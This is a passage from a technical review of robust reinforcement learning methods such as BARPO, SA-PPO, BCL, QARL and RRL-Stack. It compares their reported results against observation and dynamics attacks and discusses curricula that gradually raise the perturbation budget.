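SA-PPO and BARPO look for the same false observation. SA-PPO penalises the change in behaviour that this observation causes, whereas BARPO trains the policy to earn a high return when it acts on the observation. Li and colleagues compare the two methods to test whether the bilevel structure matters or the KL divergence is enough.

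BARPO has a higher worst-case return than SA-PPO on all four main tasks, by 54 points on Hopper, 470 on Ant and about 1,700 on both Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Its natural return, measured without an attack, is slightly higher on Hopper and HalfCheetah and slightly lower on Walker2d and Ant. The bilevel form therefore seems to help a great deal on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On Ant it is more of a trade-off, since BARPO's natural return is 343 points lower.

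A coding error may have affected this comparison. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports a mistake in the random search in the original SA-PPO code. The search needs random noise to leave its starting point, but the code multiplies that noise by the step size. On Hopper, the step size at full budget is 0.0075, which makes the noise 133 times too small. When the budget has risen to only a tenth of its full value, the noise is 1,333 times too small, and the search may hardly move.

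According to Andam and colleagues, most later codebases contain the same error. Li and colleagues used the official code for their baselines, so the SA-PPO agents may have trained against a weaker adversary than intended, unless they used SA-PPO's other search method. BARPO uses the same random search. If its code also contains the error, its agents were trained with something close to ordinary PPO early on, and the adversary's actual strength rose more gradually and over a longer period than the paper describes.

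The ablations lack two useful controls. One is an ARPO agent whose adversary minimises return with a smaller budget, which would show whether any weaker adversary helps as much as the KL adversary. The other is an ARPO agent with a less noisy adversary. Without them, it's hard to say whether BARPO does better because its adversary has a different goal, does less harm, or searches more steadily.

### A trade-off remains

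Changing κ, the weight on the adversarial loss, moves BARPO along a trade-off between the two returns:

| Task | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.3 | κ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2151 / 959 | 3684 / 1340 | 3636 / 1083 |
| Walker2d | 4672 / 1615 | 4732 / 2669 | 4401 / 3254 |
| HalfCheetah | 5133 / 749 | 4837 / 3181 | 3843 / 3436 |
| Ant | 5596 / 439 | 5557 / 1413 | 5024 / 2825 |

The main results use κ = 1.0 on Ant and 0.3 elsewhere. On HalfCheetah, 0.3 is close to an ideal compromise. Lowering κ from 1.0 to 0.3 gains 994 points of natural return and loses 255 points of worst-case return, while lowering it again to 0.1 gains only 296 and loses 2,432. Ant has no similarly good intermediate value. Hopper follows no clear pattern. At κ = 0.1 the method is nearly ordinary PPO, yet its natural return was 2,151, compared with 3,081 for PPO, probably because of chance variation between runs.

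BARPO's ranking depends on κ. At κ = 0.1 on HalfCheetah, its worst-case return of 749 is about half of SA-PPO's 1443. On Ant, linear interpolation between BARPO's results at κ = 0.3 and κ = 1.0 gives a worst-case return of about 1900 where its natural return equals SA-PPO's, compared with 2355 for SA-PPO. Li and colleagues report results for different values of κ for BARPO but not for guided ARPO. On HalfCheetah, BARPO's worst-case return varies across the three κ values by more than the gap between BARPO and guided ARPO, so a different κ might have made guided ARPO look much better.

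Users may not have to choose κ by hand. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) adjusts the equivalent weight during training. The user sets a tolerated loss, such as 20% of the natural return, which is 1,000 for a policy that earns 5,000 without an attack. After each batch of experience, the algorithm estimates an upper limit on the loss under attack, then raises the weight if the estimate exceeds the tolerated loss and lowers it otherwise.

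Applied to SA-PPO's penalty, this method raised the worst-case return from 3796 to 4802 on HalfCheetah and from 401 to 3866 on Walker2d. On Hopper, it did not improve the worst-case return (1129 before, 1074 after) and cut the natural return from 3555 to 2276. The method also rescales the gradients so that neither objective dominates, so the changing weight may not account for all of the improvement. A stricter tolerance did not always make the policy more robust. In a variant built on RADIAL's loss, tightening the tolerance from 20% to 10% on HalfCheetah cut the return under the RS attack from 4680 to 888. Nobody appears to have tried an adaptive weight with BARPO.

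### How far to trust the numbers

The returns vary widely between episodes. On HalfCheetah, BARPO's worst-case return is 3181 with a standard deviation of 1593, and WocaR-PPO's is 2270 with a standard deviation of 1318. Over 50 episodes, the standard errors are about 225 and 186, so the gap of 911 is roughly three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. On Hopper, the gap of 54 is only 1.3 times its standard error, which is too small to count as a lead.

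These calculations compare one BARPO agent with one agent from another method, so they don't show how often a newly trained BARPO agent would do as well. Li and colleagues ran the learned attacks only on the chosen agent, so they have no spread of worst-case returns across the 17 agents. One of those attacks, PA-AD, produced BARPO's worst result on Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. An agent that is the median of 17 under the attacks that need less computation could be well above or below the median under PA-AD. Choosing the median agent still guards against reporting one lucky run.

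Li and colleagues argue that BARPO's lead is statistically significant because its mean usually exceeds a baseline's mean plus one standard deviation. With PPO among the baselines, this holds in 11 of 16 comparisons of worst-case return but only 6 of 16 comparisons of natural return. This criterion also isn't a significance test, and it too relies on one agent per method.

To show that BARPO isn't sensitive to its inner search, Li and colleagues ran an ablation that varied the number of search steps from 10 to 20 and the step size by up to a factor of three. The "worst" returns they report mostly stay steady, but these appear to leave out the SA-RL and PA-AD attacks, so the ablation supports the claim only for the weaker attacks. The worst return for Ant at the standard settings, 4171, is exactly the main results' figure for the RS attack, while PA-AD reduced that agent's return to 2825.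 On Walker2d, an agent with a natural return of 4401 has a worst return of 4140 in this ablation, but an agent with the same natural return has a worst return of 3254 in the κ sweep.

### Stronger attackers and better-tuned rivals

A learned attack has settings, such as its learning rate, and a badly tuned attacker makes an agent look more robust than it is. Andam and colleagues trained six kinds of robust agent and attacked each with 432 versions of the learned attack PA-AD. The strongest 5% of settings against one agent were mostly not among the strongest against another. Testing with a few fixed attackers can therefore overstate the robustness of whichever method they are least suited to attacking. For their main results, they used 2,328 learned attackers per method on each task.

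They did not test BARPO, but they re-tested its rivals on three of the same tasks, with the same perturbation budgets and 2 million training steps. The table compares the rivals' worst-case returns from both 2026 papers with those reported by Li and colleagues. For WocaR-PPO, it uses the version with SA-PPO's penalty added, which is closest to the original method.

| Task | SA-PPO (Li) | SA-PPO (Andam) | WocaR-PPO (Li) | WocaR-PPO with penalty (Andam) | BARPO (Li) |
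|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1286 | 1129 | 1171 | 1151 | 1340 |
| Walker2d | 997 | 401 | 1064 | 4444 | 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 1443 | 3796 | 2270 | 4397 | 3181 |

More attackers can only lower a given agent's worst-case score, so SA-PPO's fall on Walker2d is expected. But WocaR-PPO's worst-case score on Walker2d is four times higher in the newer tests, despite the far larger set of attackers, and its worst-case scores on both Walker2d and HalfCheetah are well above BARPO's.

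This doesn't show that WocaR-PPO is the better method. Andam and colleagues searched over many training settings and reported the agent that held up best under attack, whereas Li and colleagues reported a median agent. The two groups may also have used different versions of the tasks, and BARPO might improve just as much with the same tuning. But WocaR-PPO's score differed between the two groups by more than BARPO's lead over it, so the lead on Walker2d and HalfCheetah could come largely from how well each method was tuned.

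Li and colleagues have released their code, so others could test BARPO independently, which would settle more than further argument. Later benchmarks have so far not included it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, test 17 other robust methods under 273 kinds and levels of disturbance, and *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* trains agents with PPO, SA-PPO and WocaR-PPO only. BARPO's results all concern attacks on observations. Testing it against other disturbances would also be worthwhile, because Chen and colleagues found that the type of disturbance a method targets does not reliably predict where it performs best.

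### Nobody tested the ramp separately

BARPO, SA-PPO and WocaR-PPO all trained with the same kind of gradual increase in the perturbation budget, and Li and colleagues don't report results for any agent trained at the full budget from the start. The experiments therefore can't show how much of BARPO's performance depends on starting with weak attacks.

The KL adversary might work just as well at full strength from the first iteration, or the robot might first need to learn to walk under nearly ordinary training before the attacks become serious. Retraining BARPO and ARPO with a constant budget would show which is true, and would take about two hours per agent on the smaller tasks.

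## How do methods that gradually raise the perturbation budget work?

These methods first let the agent learn its task with little or no interference, then strengthen the attacks step by step. The simplest ones follow a fixed schedule, while later ones try to adjust the attacks to the agent's performance.

In the two-state problem, the strongest adversary can trap the agent at "always $a_2$" by swapping the states. Raising the budget gradually could prevent this. Suppose the adversary needs a budget of at least 0.05 to make one state look like the other. Below that budget, training works as it does under SPO, and the agent can reach "always $a_1$". Once the budget reaches 0.05, the adversary can swap the states, but this does no harm because the agent now takes $a_1$ in both. This only works if the agent finishes learning "always $a_1$" before the budget reaches 0.05.

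### Fixed ramps

SA-PPO and WocaR-PPO raise the budget linearly over the first three quarters of training and then hold it constant, a schedule that BARPO later adopted. For an Ant agent that trains for 10 million steps with a final budget of 0.15, the budget is 0.05 after 2.5 million steps, 0.10 after 5 million, and 0.15 from 7.5 million onwards.

Because the budget starts at zero, the robot can learn to walk before it has to walk on misleading readings.

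RADIAL also raises its budget gradually, partly because its bounds on the network's output become less accurate as the budget grows. It computes these bounds with interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value each part of the network could take. For example, a network that computes $x - x$ always outputs 0, but if $x$ can vary by $\epsilon$ either way, interval arithmetic gives a range from $-2\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$. Such errors can also build up from layer to layer, so a large budget may give an untrained network bounds too wide to be useful for training.

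Raising the budget on a fixed schedule takes almost no extra computation, but the budget keeps rising even if the robot has not yet learned to walk. The final budget must also be one that the agent can handle.

### Repeated runs at each budget

Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, wanted agents that could withstand much larger perturbations. Raising the budget one level at a time is risky, because if training goes badly at one level, every later level starts from a damaged policy. Their method, BCL, trains several times at each level and keeps the best result:

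1. Choose a rising list of budgets, such as 4/255, 5/255 and so on up to 25/255, and a policy that can already withstand 3/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 25/255 lets the adversary change each pixel by about a tenth of its range.
2. Train up to $K$ times at the current level, starting each run from the best policy so far. Within a run, the budget rises smoothly from the previous level to the new one.
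3. Score each resulting policy by its natural return plus the average of its returns under attack at the current and previous budgets. Keep the policy with the highest score.
4. Test that policy at higher budgets, and skip any levels it has already mastered.

The score gives natural return as much weight as the two attacked returns combined. Suppose one policy earns 21 without an attack and 10 and 18 under the two attacks, for a score of 35. Another earns 12 without an attack and 20 under each attack, for a score of 32. BCL keeps the first policy, although the second is more robust. Wu and Vorobeychik found that policies with a high natural return tend to train more stably at later levels.

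The conservative version of BCL always completes all $K$ runs and never skips a level. The opportunistic version stops early when a policy passes a threshold, then jumps to the lowest budget at which that policy still fails. Neither version lowers the budget, and both raise it after $K$ runs even if no run reached the threshold.

### Results on Atari

Wu and Vorobeychik tested BCL on four Atari games with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. They ran each experiment three times and reported the median agent's lowest return under four gradient-based attacks. The table shows results for two of the games. Pong scores run from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21, when it wins them all. "Adversarial examples" means training on specific false screens, and "RADIAL loss" means training on calculated limits.

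| Training method | Starting policy | Pong, 10/255 | Pong, 20/255 | Pong, 25/255 | BankHeist, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, one level | Ordinary DQN | 9.9 | −20.8 | −21.0 | 5.5 |
| Adversarial examples, one run per level | Ordinary DQN | 20.4 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial examples, conservative BCL | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 988.5 |
| Adversarial examples, opportunistic BCL | RADIAL | 21.0 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 664.0 |
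| RADIAL loss, one run per level | RADIAL | −20.6 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 59.5 |
| RADIAL loss, BCL | RADIAL | 21.0 | −20.9 | −21.0 | 1223.5 |

On Pong, BCL won nearly every point at a perturbation budget of 25/255, whereas the best earlier method withstood only 5/255. That earlier result came from a version of RADIAL built on a different learning algorithm, A3C. The DQN version of RADIAL, which is closer to BCL, scored −17.7 at 5/255.

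Comparing BCL with the simpler curriculum of one run per level does not isolate the benefit of repeating runs. With adversarial examples, BCL started from a RADIAL policy, while the simpler curriculum started from an ordinary DQN. The loss weights also differed. On Pong, BCL kept the ordinary loss at 80%, while the simpler curriculum lowered it from 100% to 50% during each run. BCL's lead may therefore come partly from its better starting policy and the greater weight it gave the ordinary loss.

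The last two rows of the table make a fairer comparison, because both methods used the same loss and started from RADIAL. At 10/255 on Pong, allowing up to three runs per level raised the score from −20.6 to 21.0. The separate results for BankHeist suggest that repetition mainly improved reliability, since a single pass through the levels could work as well as BCL but usually didn't. At 10/255, the three agents scored 1243, 60 and 199 with one run per level, and 1224, 1201 and 1161 with BCL.

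Training did not always have to be repeated at each perturbation budget. On RoadRunner, two of the three BCL agents trained with the RADIAL loss needed only one run per budget. Wu and Vorobeychik found PPO stable enough to use one run per budget throughout. On FruitBot, a game with randomly generated levels, an agent trained with PPO at a single target budget also became much more robust to perturbations of up to 20/255.

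The strongest results on BankHeist and RoadRunner came from training the agent with the RADIAL loss until its performance began to deteriorate, then switching to the adversarial-example loss. On BankHeist, this agent earned 961.5 at 15/255, where the original RADIAL agent earned nothing. Its natural return fell about 10%, from 1349.5 to 1215.

Part of BCL's apparent robustness could come from the choice of attacks. The RADIAL-trained BCL agent for Pong had near-zero gradients almost everywhere, which makes gradient-based attacks ineffective without making the policy safe. Wu and Vorobeychik therefore added attacks that try 1,000 random starting points. They did not use learned attacks, such as SA-RL and PA-AD, which can plan over a whole episode.

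### The cost of repeating runs

Each Atari run used 4.5 million frames. Slides by Wu and Vorobeychik give the average number of runs for each version of BCL, and the paper lists the figures by game:

| Version | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 66 | 51 | 60 | 36 |
| Opportunistic | 19.3 | 24.0 | 41.7 | 20.3 |

Conservative BCL used about 297 million frames on Pong, and opportunistic BCL used about 87 million. Skipping levels halved the total number of runs across the four games, but saved only about 30% on BankHeist.

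More training alone does not explain BCL's success on Pong. A curriculum with one run at each level from 1/255 to 25/255 takes 25 runs, more than opportunistic BCL used. But the agents trained at a single level had only one run each, so their poor results don't show what a constant perturbation budget could achieve with as much training as BCL.

The added training time is a bigger problem for slower tasks. On the platform game Jumper, one PPO run took 34 hours on a single graphics card. Opportunistic BCL needed four runs, or about 136 hours, when it started from ordinary PPO. The resulting agent earned more than twice the return of ordinary PPO under attacks with budgets of 10/255 and above.

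### A budget that responds to the price of robustness

*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) replaces the list of levels with a formula that adjusts the budget after every round of training. Its adversary attacks the dynamics. For each state and action, it can replace the unperturbed distribution over next states, $P_0$, with any distribution whose KL divergence from $P_0$ is at most the budget $\epsilon$.

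Searching through all those distributions would be impractical, so the method uses an equivalent problem with a single unknown number, $\beta$:

$$\min_{p:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|P_0)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{p}[V] \;=\; \max_{\beta>0}\left\{-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[e^{-V/\beta}\right]-\beta\epsilon\right\}$$

Here $V$ is the value of the next state. At the best $\beta$, raising the budget by a small amount $\Delta$ lets the adversary reduce the expected value by about $\beta\Delta$ more at that step. A small neural network learns to estimate $\beta$ for each state and action.

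The formula weighs this price against a penalty for being far from the target budget. Let $\bar\beta$ be the average price over recent experience. The next budget is

$$\epsilon_{t+1}=\epsilon_t+\lambda\left[\,2\alpha(\epsilon_{\text{target}}-\epsilon_t)-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\beta\,\right]$$

The setting $\alpha$ determines how strongly each update moves the budget up towards the target, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for the penalty over future steps. The algorithm keeps the updated budget between 0 and the target.

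Suppose the target is 1, the current budget is 0.2, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.001$. The update has a target term of 16, which raises the budget, and a $\bar\beta$ term, which lowers it. If $\bar\beta$ is 0.05, the $\bar\beta$ term is 4.95 and the budget rises to about 0.211. If $\bar\beta$ is 0.2, the $\bar\beta$ term is 19.8 and the budget falls to about 0.196.

The budget may also stop short of its target. With a constant penalty of 0.05, it settles at about 0.75. The paper's convergence theorem reflects this, since its bound on the gradient at the target budget includes an error that grows with $\bar\beta$ and shrinks with $\alpha$. Even without that error, the theorem would guarantee only an approximately stationary policy, which could still perform poorly.

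An agent can have a low price of robustness without having learned to handle the current budget. A robot that falls over immediately under any dynamics earns so little return that perturbations can barely reduce it, so its price of robustness is close to zero. The formula would raise its budget just as it would for a highly robust agent. BCL's score avoids this problem because it measures returns directly.

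### What a schedule can preserve when the dynamics change

With observation attacks, a schedule can lead the agent towards the same policy throughout training, provided no permitted perturbation changes the best action. With attacks on the dynamics, the agent isn't guaranteed to have a single target policy, as we saw in the choice between the cliff path and the inland path.

A self-paced schedule can preserve useful skills, such as balancing or taking a step. It can also limit how much return the current policy loses each time the budget increases, because a small increase causes only a small loss. But it won't necessarily preserve the best policy.

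### Results of the self-paced method

Satheesh and colleagues tested their schedule with three learning algorithms on four MuJoCo tasks. Each agent trained for 1 million steps, and each result averages five training runs. They compared the schedule with ordinary training, a constant full budget, a linear ramp and several other curricula, including SPACE, which raises the budget only when the agent's estimated robust return stops improving.

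The tests used random noise in the observations, random actions, and random changes to the physics. The next table shows the returns of PPO agents when each physics parameter could vary by up to 30%.

| Task | No adversary | Constant full budget | Linear ramp | SPACE | Self-paced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 856 | 998 | 617 | 665 | 1602 |
| Walker2d | 915 | 393 | 637 | 908 | 1078 |
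| Humanoid | 132 | 137 | 146 | 135 | 219 |
| Hopper | 562 | 394 | 585 | 566 | 654 |

The self-paced agents did best on all four tasks, but their lead over ordinary PPO was clear only on HalfCheetah; on the other three, the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The self-paced method came first or second in 154 of the 180 combinations of algorithm, task and disturbance, and Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% over the next-best method. None of the tests used an adversary that searches for the most harmful disturbance, so the results don't measure worst-case robustness.

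It is also uncertain whether the gains come from facing a stronger adversary. KL divergence is infinite if the adversary gives any probability to a next state that has zero probability under $P_0$. In these MuJoCo tasks, the physics engine produces one next state for each state and action. If the KL constraint is taken literally, the adversary therefore has no other next state to choose, whether its budget is 0 or 1. The equivalent problem for $\beta$ gives the same answer, because with a single next state the expression in brackets becomes $V-\beta\epsilon$, which is largest when $\beta$ is close to zero.

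If the network learned this, the price term would vanish, and the budget would follow a smooth curve towards its target however well the agent was doing. The reported budgets rise smoothly and steadily, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Ordinary SAC, one of the three algorithms, also scored almost the same on HalfCheetah as SAC with a constant full budget (8130 and 8067 with physics changes of up to 10%). PPO on Hopper fits less well, since a constant full budget cut its return from 1083 to 529 in the same test. The budget evidently had some effect there, perhaps because an imperfect estimate of $\beta$ lowered the values used in training.

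Satheesh and colleagues suggest that their objective helps by encouraging exploration. The method remained stable when they changed $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ by factors of about ten, so the exact timing of the increases may not matter much.

### Drones under false satellite signals

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) used a rising budget to prepare simulated drones for false positioning signals. Each drone has to reach a destination while avoiding moving obstacles, and it relies on satellite navigation for its position.

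Training starts from a drone policy that can already handle interference with its actions. An adversary then uses projected gradient descent to alter the drone's observations. The perturbation budget rises from 2.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.25, which gives 13 stages.

At each stage, the method is also meant to keep the agent's value estimates from drifting. The training loss compares the distribution of temporal-difference errors with the distribution from the previous stage. Each error is the difference between an estimate of future reward and the reward received plus the estimate at the next step. For two batches of equal size, the calculation sorts the errors in each batch and averages the absolute differences between matching positions. For example, errors of 1, 2 and 6 in one batch and 1, 2 and 9 in the other give a distance of $(0+0+3)/3 = 1$.

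Similar error distributions do not guarantee accurate values, and Panda and colleagues apply no separate loss to correct the values during these stages. According to their theory, performance under a new attack changes by a limited amount if the attack produces errors similar to those of the final stage. A user would have to measure whether a real attack meets that condition.

The experiments compared the method with an ordinary agent and four robust alternatives: two methods designed for action attacks, adversarial meta-learning, and AutoLiRPA. In one test, an attacker shifted the drone's reported position by a constant amount. The curriculum-trained drone reached its destination within 500 steps in 99–100% of missions, compared with 20–24% for the best robust alternative. The ordinary agent did better than the robust alternatives but much worse than the curriculum-trained one. These figures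 measure only arrivals, so successful missions may have included conflicts with obstacles.

In another test, the attacker gradually shifted the reported position to make obstacles seem farther away. Most drones still reached their destinations, but the curriculum-trained drone needed up to about 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative.

These are large improvements, especially since training did not include false satellite signals. However, Panda and colleagues also used a constant false signal to compare policies from different stages, so this attack influenced which policy they kept. They chose the one from $\epsilon = 4.0$, which had fewer conflicts in the median episode and more consistent results than the policies from 3.0 and 5.0.

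They also compared step sizes between budgets, and steps of 0.25 gave higher and steadier rewards than steps of 1.0 or 2.0. But a range from 2.0 to 5.0 has 13 stages with a step of 0.25, four with a step of 1.0 and two with a step of 2.0. Unless the agents with larger steps trained longer at each stage, the agents with the smallest step also trained the most. The comparisons do not include an agent trained with the same loss at a constant budget, so it is unclear how much raising the budget helps.

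### How the schedules differ

| Method | What triggers an increase | Can the budget fall? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ramp | A set number of iterations | No | Almost none |
| BCL | Up to $K$ runs at each level, with skipping for strong policies | No | About 19 to 66 full runs per Atari game |
| Self-paced method | A low estimated price of robustness | Yes, although it rose steadily in the reported runs | A small extra network, with five updates per round |
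| Drone curriculum | A set number of episodes | No | 2.35 hours after the initial robust training |

The drone paper's text also describes using the distance between error distributions to decide when to move to the next stage, but its printed algorithm only counts episodes.

Andam and colleagues' adaptive penalty weight and Schott and colleagues' state-dependent attack sizes, both from 2026, also respond to the agent, but neither method raises and lowers a single budget as training proceeds.

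Lowering the budget could help when a policy collapses. If every BCL run fails at 15/255, the method selects the best failed run and continues to 16/255. A reversible schedule could return to 14/255 and let the agent recover. BCL's repeated runs make such a collapse less likely, but they require much more computation.

A schedule based on performance also needs a reliable test of robustness. On FruitBot, Wu and Vorobeychik sometimes found that their fast, one-step training attack barely reduced the agent's return, while a 30-step attack showed that the agent was still fragile. A schedule that relied on the training attack would have raised the budget anyway. Wu and Vorobeychik stopped training in these cases because continuing with an ineffective attack made the agent less robust.

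## What happens when the adversary's skill or goal is varied instead?

A method can vary how well the adversary chooses its attacks, or what the adversary aims to achieve, instead of raising its budget. In most of these methods, the adversary attacks the robot's body, actions or surroundings rather than its observations. The best policy can then change with the adversary, as with the cliff path and the inland path, so it matters whether training ends on the original worst-case objective or a softer one.

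### A game between two learners

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent and an adversary together. The adversary sees the same state as the agent and pushes on chosen points of the robot, such as Hopper's foot. Its reward is the negative of the agent's, which makes this a zero-sum game. If $J(\pi,\nu)$ is the agent's return against adversary $\nu$, the solution is a pair of policies for which

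$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu} J(\pi,\nu) \;=\; \min_{\nu}\max_{\pi} J(\pi,\nu)$$

At such a pair, called a Nash equilibrium or saddle point, neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. The time needed to compute one exactly grows exponentially with the number of actions. The method, RARL, instead trains the agent for some iterations against a frozen adversary, then trains the adversary against the frozen agent, and repeats.

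Training the agent and the adversary in turns can cycle without converging. Suppose an adversary pushes a robot from the left or the right, and the robot can lean either way. Leaning into the push scores 1 and leaning away scores 0. At the saddle point, both choose at random with equal probability, and the robot scores 0.5 on average. But a robot that trains for long enough against pushes from the left learns to always lean left. The adversary then learns to push from the right, the robot learns to lean right, and neither gets closer to choosing at random. Shorter training phases make the swings smaller, but don't guarantee that they die out.

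The adversary's maximum force sets its strength in RARL. At zero force the method is ordinary training, while a very large force makes learning unstable and can stop the agent from ever completing the task. Pinto and colleagues found that RARL with moderate forces could raise the natural return. The best of 50 RARL agents scored 5444 on HalfCheetah and 5854 on Walker2d, compared with 5093 and 5418 for ordinary training, and the two methods were about level on Hopper.

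Zero-sum training was less successful in the simulated driving tests of *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It gave poor safety and efficiency, probably because the adversary became too strong for the agent to recover. Giving the adversary a partly cooperative reward and averaging each side's behaviour over training worked much better. The zero-sum game did poorly even with averaging.

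### An adversary that makes mistakes

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, keep RARL's forces but start with an unskilled adversary. Their method, QARL, adds entropy, a measure of randomness written $H$, to the game:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\; J(\pi,\nu) + \beta H(\pi) - \tau H(\nu)$$

The adversary minimises this expression, so the last term rewards it for acting randomly. The temperature $\tau$ sets how large that reward is. If $Q(s,b)$ is the agent's expected return after the adversary takes action $b$ in state $s$, the adversary's best response is

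$$\nu(b|s) \;\propto\; e^{-Q(s,b)/\tau}$$

When both sides respond in this way, they are at a quantal response equilibrium. This generalises the Nash equilibrium to players who make mistakes, but who make a mistake less often the more it reduces their reward.

Take an adversary with two possible pushes, one of which leaves the agent with a return of 40 and the other with 60. The chance of the more harmful push is $1/(1+e^{-20/\tau})$:

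| Temperature $\tau$ | Chance of the more harmful push | Agent's average return |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 50.5% | 49.9 |
| 20 | 73.1% | 45.4 |
| 5 | 98.2% | 40.4 |
| 1 | over 99.99% | 40.0 |

A high temperature also makes the adversary's choices change less as the agent learns. Suppose the agent's return is 49 under the first push and 51 under the second, and the agent then improves the first to 52. A fully rational adversary switches from always choosing the first push to always choosing the second. At $\tau = 20$, the chance of the first push falls only from 52% to 49%, so the agent faces nearly the same problem as before.

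An adversary at a constant temperature, like one with a fixed budget, can do more harm as the agent improves. If the gap between the two pushes grows from 20 to 200, an adversary at $\tau = 20$ that chose the harmful push 73% of the time will choose it almost always.

### How QARL lowers the temperature

QARL draws the temperature from a gamma distribution $p_\omega$ and updates that distribution after each round of training by solving

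$$\min_{\omega}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\omega\,\|\,p_{\text{target}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\omega}[J] \ge \xi, \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\omega\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}) \le 0.5$$

The target has an average temperature of 0.001, which is close to full rationality. The first constraint stops the adversary from improving if that would push the agent's return below a floor $\xi$, and the second limits how far the temperature can move in one update. On Hopper, where $\xi$ was 5, the temperature fell while the return was above the floor and held steady or rose when the return was below it. Unlike BCL's list of budgets, this curriculum can return to a weaker adversary.

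The user still has to choose the floor. On the Cheetah task, floors of 20 and 30 gave average returns of 265 and 267 under changed physics, while floors of 5 and 100 gave 234 and 233. The limit on each update also affects the return. On a cartpole task with sparse rewards, raising this limit from 0.5 to 0.7 cut the return from 184 to 0.

Reddi and colleagues describe the first adversary as completely random, but their settings start the temperature at an average of 0.05. At that temperature, an adversary choosing between two pushes would pick the more harmful one 98% of the time if the returns differed by 0.2. The adversary therefore starts close to random only if its choice of push barely changes an untrained agent's return.

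### Results of the bounded-rationality curriculum

The experiments cover 15 simulated control tasks with ten training runs each. The baseline is soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the agent for randomness as well as return. In the table, "robustness" means returns when masses and friction change and no adversary is present. The version of RARL with gradient noise comes from *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020), where the noise is meant to help training escape poor solutions.

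| Method | Performance relative to SAC | Robustness relative to SAC |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with gradient noise | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Linear ramp in adversary strength | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Maximum force raised by QARL's rule | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because both use the same automatic rule, one to change the adversary's force and the other to change its skill. Changing skill worked far better. One possible reason is that an unskilled adversary still pushes hard, so the agent practises recovering from many different pushes from the start, whereas an adversary with little force hardly disturbs the agent.

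In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a windy area to reach a goal. The robot trained with RARL failed to learn the task, while the one trained with QARL learned to brace one leg against the ground while moving the others. The QARL robot could withstand winds four times as strong as those in training.

The evidence for robustness to a worst-case adversary is much weaker. Reddi and colleagues froze each finished agent and trained a new adversary against it, but this adversary was often ineffective. SAC agents, which were trained without an adversary, had a return of 317 on Cheetah without the new adversary and 312 with it, and 329 in both conditions on a walking robot's running task. On a task where Hopper has to stand, SAC's return rose from 8 to 248 when the adversary was added, so the adversary somehow made the task easier. Where the adversary did reduce returns, QARL offered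 little protection. On a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards, the adversary cut SAC's return from 498 to 33 and QARL's from 495 to 48.

Reddi and colleagues also compared the automatic rule with lowering the temperature linearly. The automatic rule scored higher under changed physics, with 260 against 233 on Cheetah and 28 against 19 on Hopper. But QARL scored 43 on the same Hopper test in the main comparison, so its Hopper score differed between the two experiments by more than its lead over the linear schedule.

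QARL's final objective is essentially RARL's original one, provided the agent stays above the floor long enough for the temperature to fall near zero.

### Keeping the adversary's challenges solvable

A different approach is to change what the adversary wants for good. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang and colleagues (2022) give the adversary credit for environments in which a good agent could succeed. Their method, RRL-Stack, trains a second agent, the oracle, in the environment that the adversary has created. With $\theta$ for the main agent's parameters, $\psi$ for the adversary's, and $V^*(\psi)$ for the highest return possible in that environment, the problem is

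$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta,\psi^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \psi^* \in \arg\max_{\psi}\; \big[-w\,J(\theta,\psi) + (1-w)\,V^*(\psi)\big]$$

The oracle's return serves as an estimate of $V^*$. At $w = 1$ the adversary seeks the worst case. At $w = 0.5$ it maximises the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. At $w = 0$ it makes the environment as easy as possible. The last three columns below show the adversary's score for three kinds of traffic:

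| Traffic | Agent's return | Best possible return | $w=1$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 90 | 100 | −90 | 5 | 100 |
| Heavy | 20 | 80 | −20 | 30 | 80 |
| Blocked | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

The worst-case adversary blocks the road, so the agent learns nothing. At $w = 0.5$, the adversary chooses heavy traffic instead, where the agent has the most to learn.

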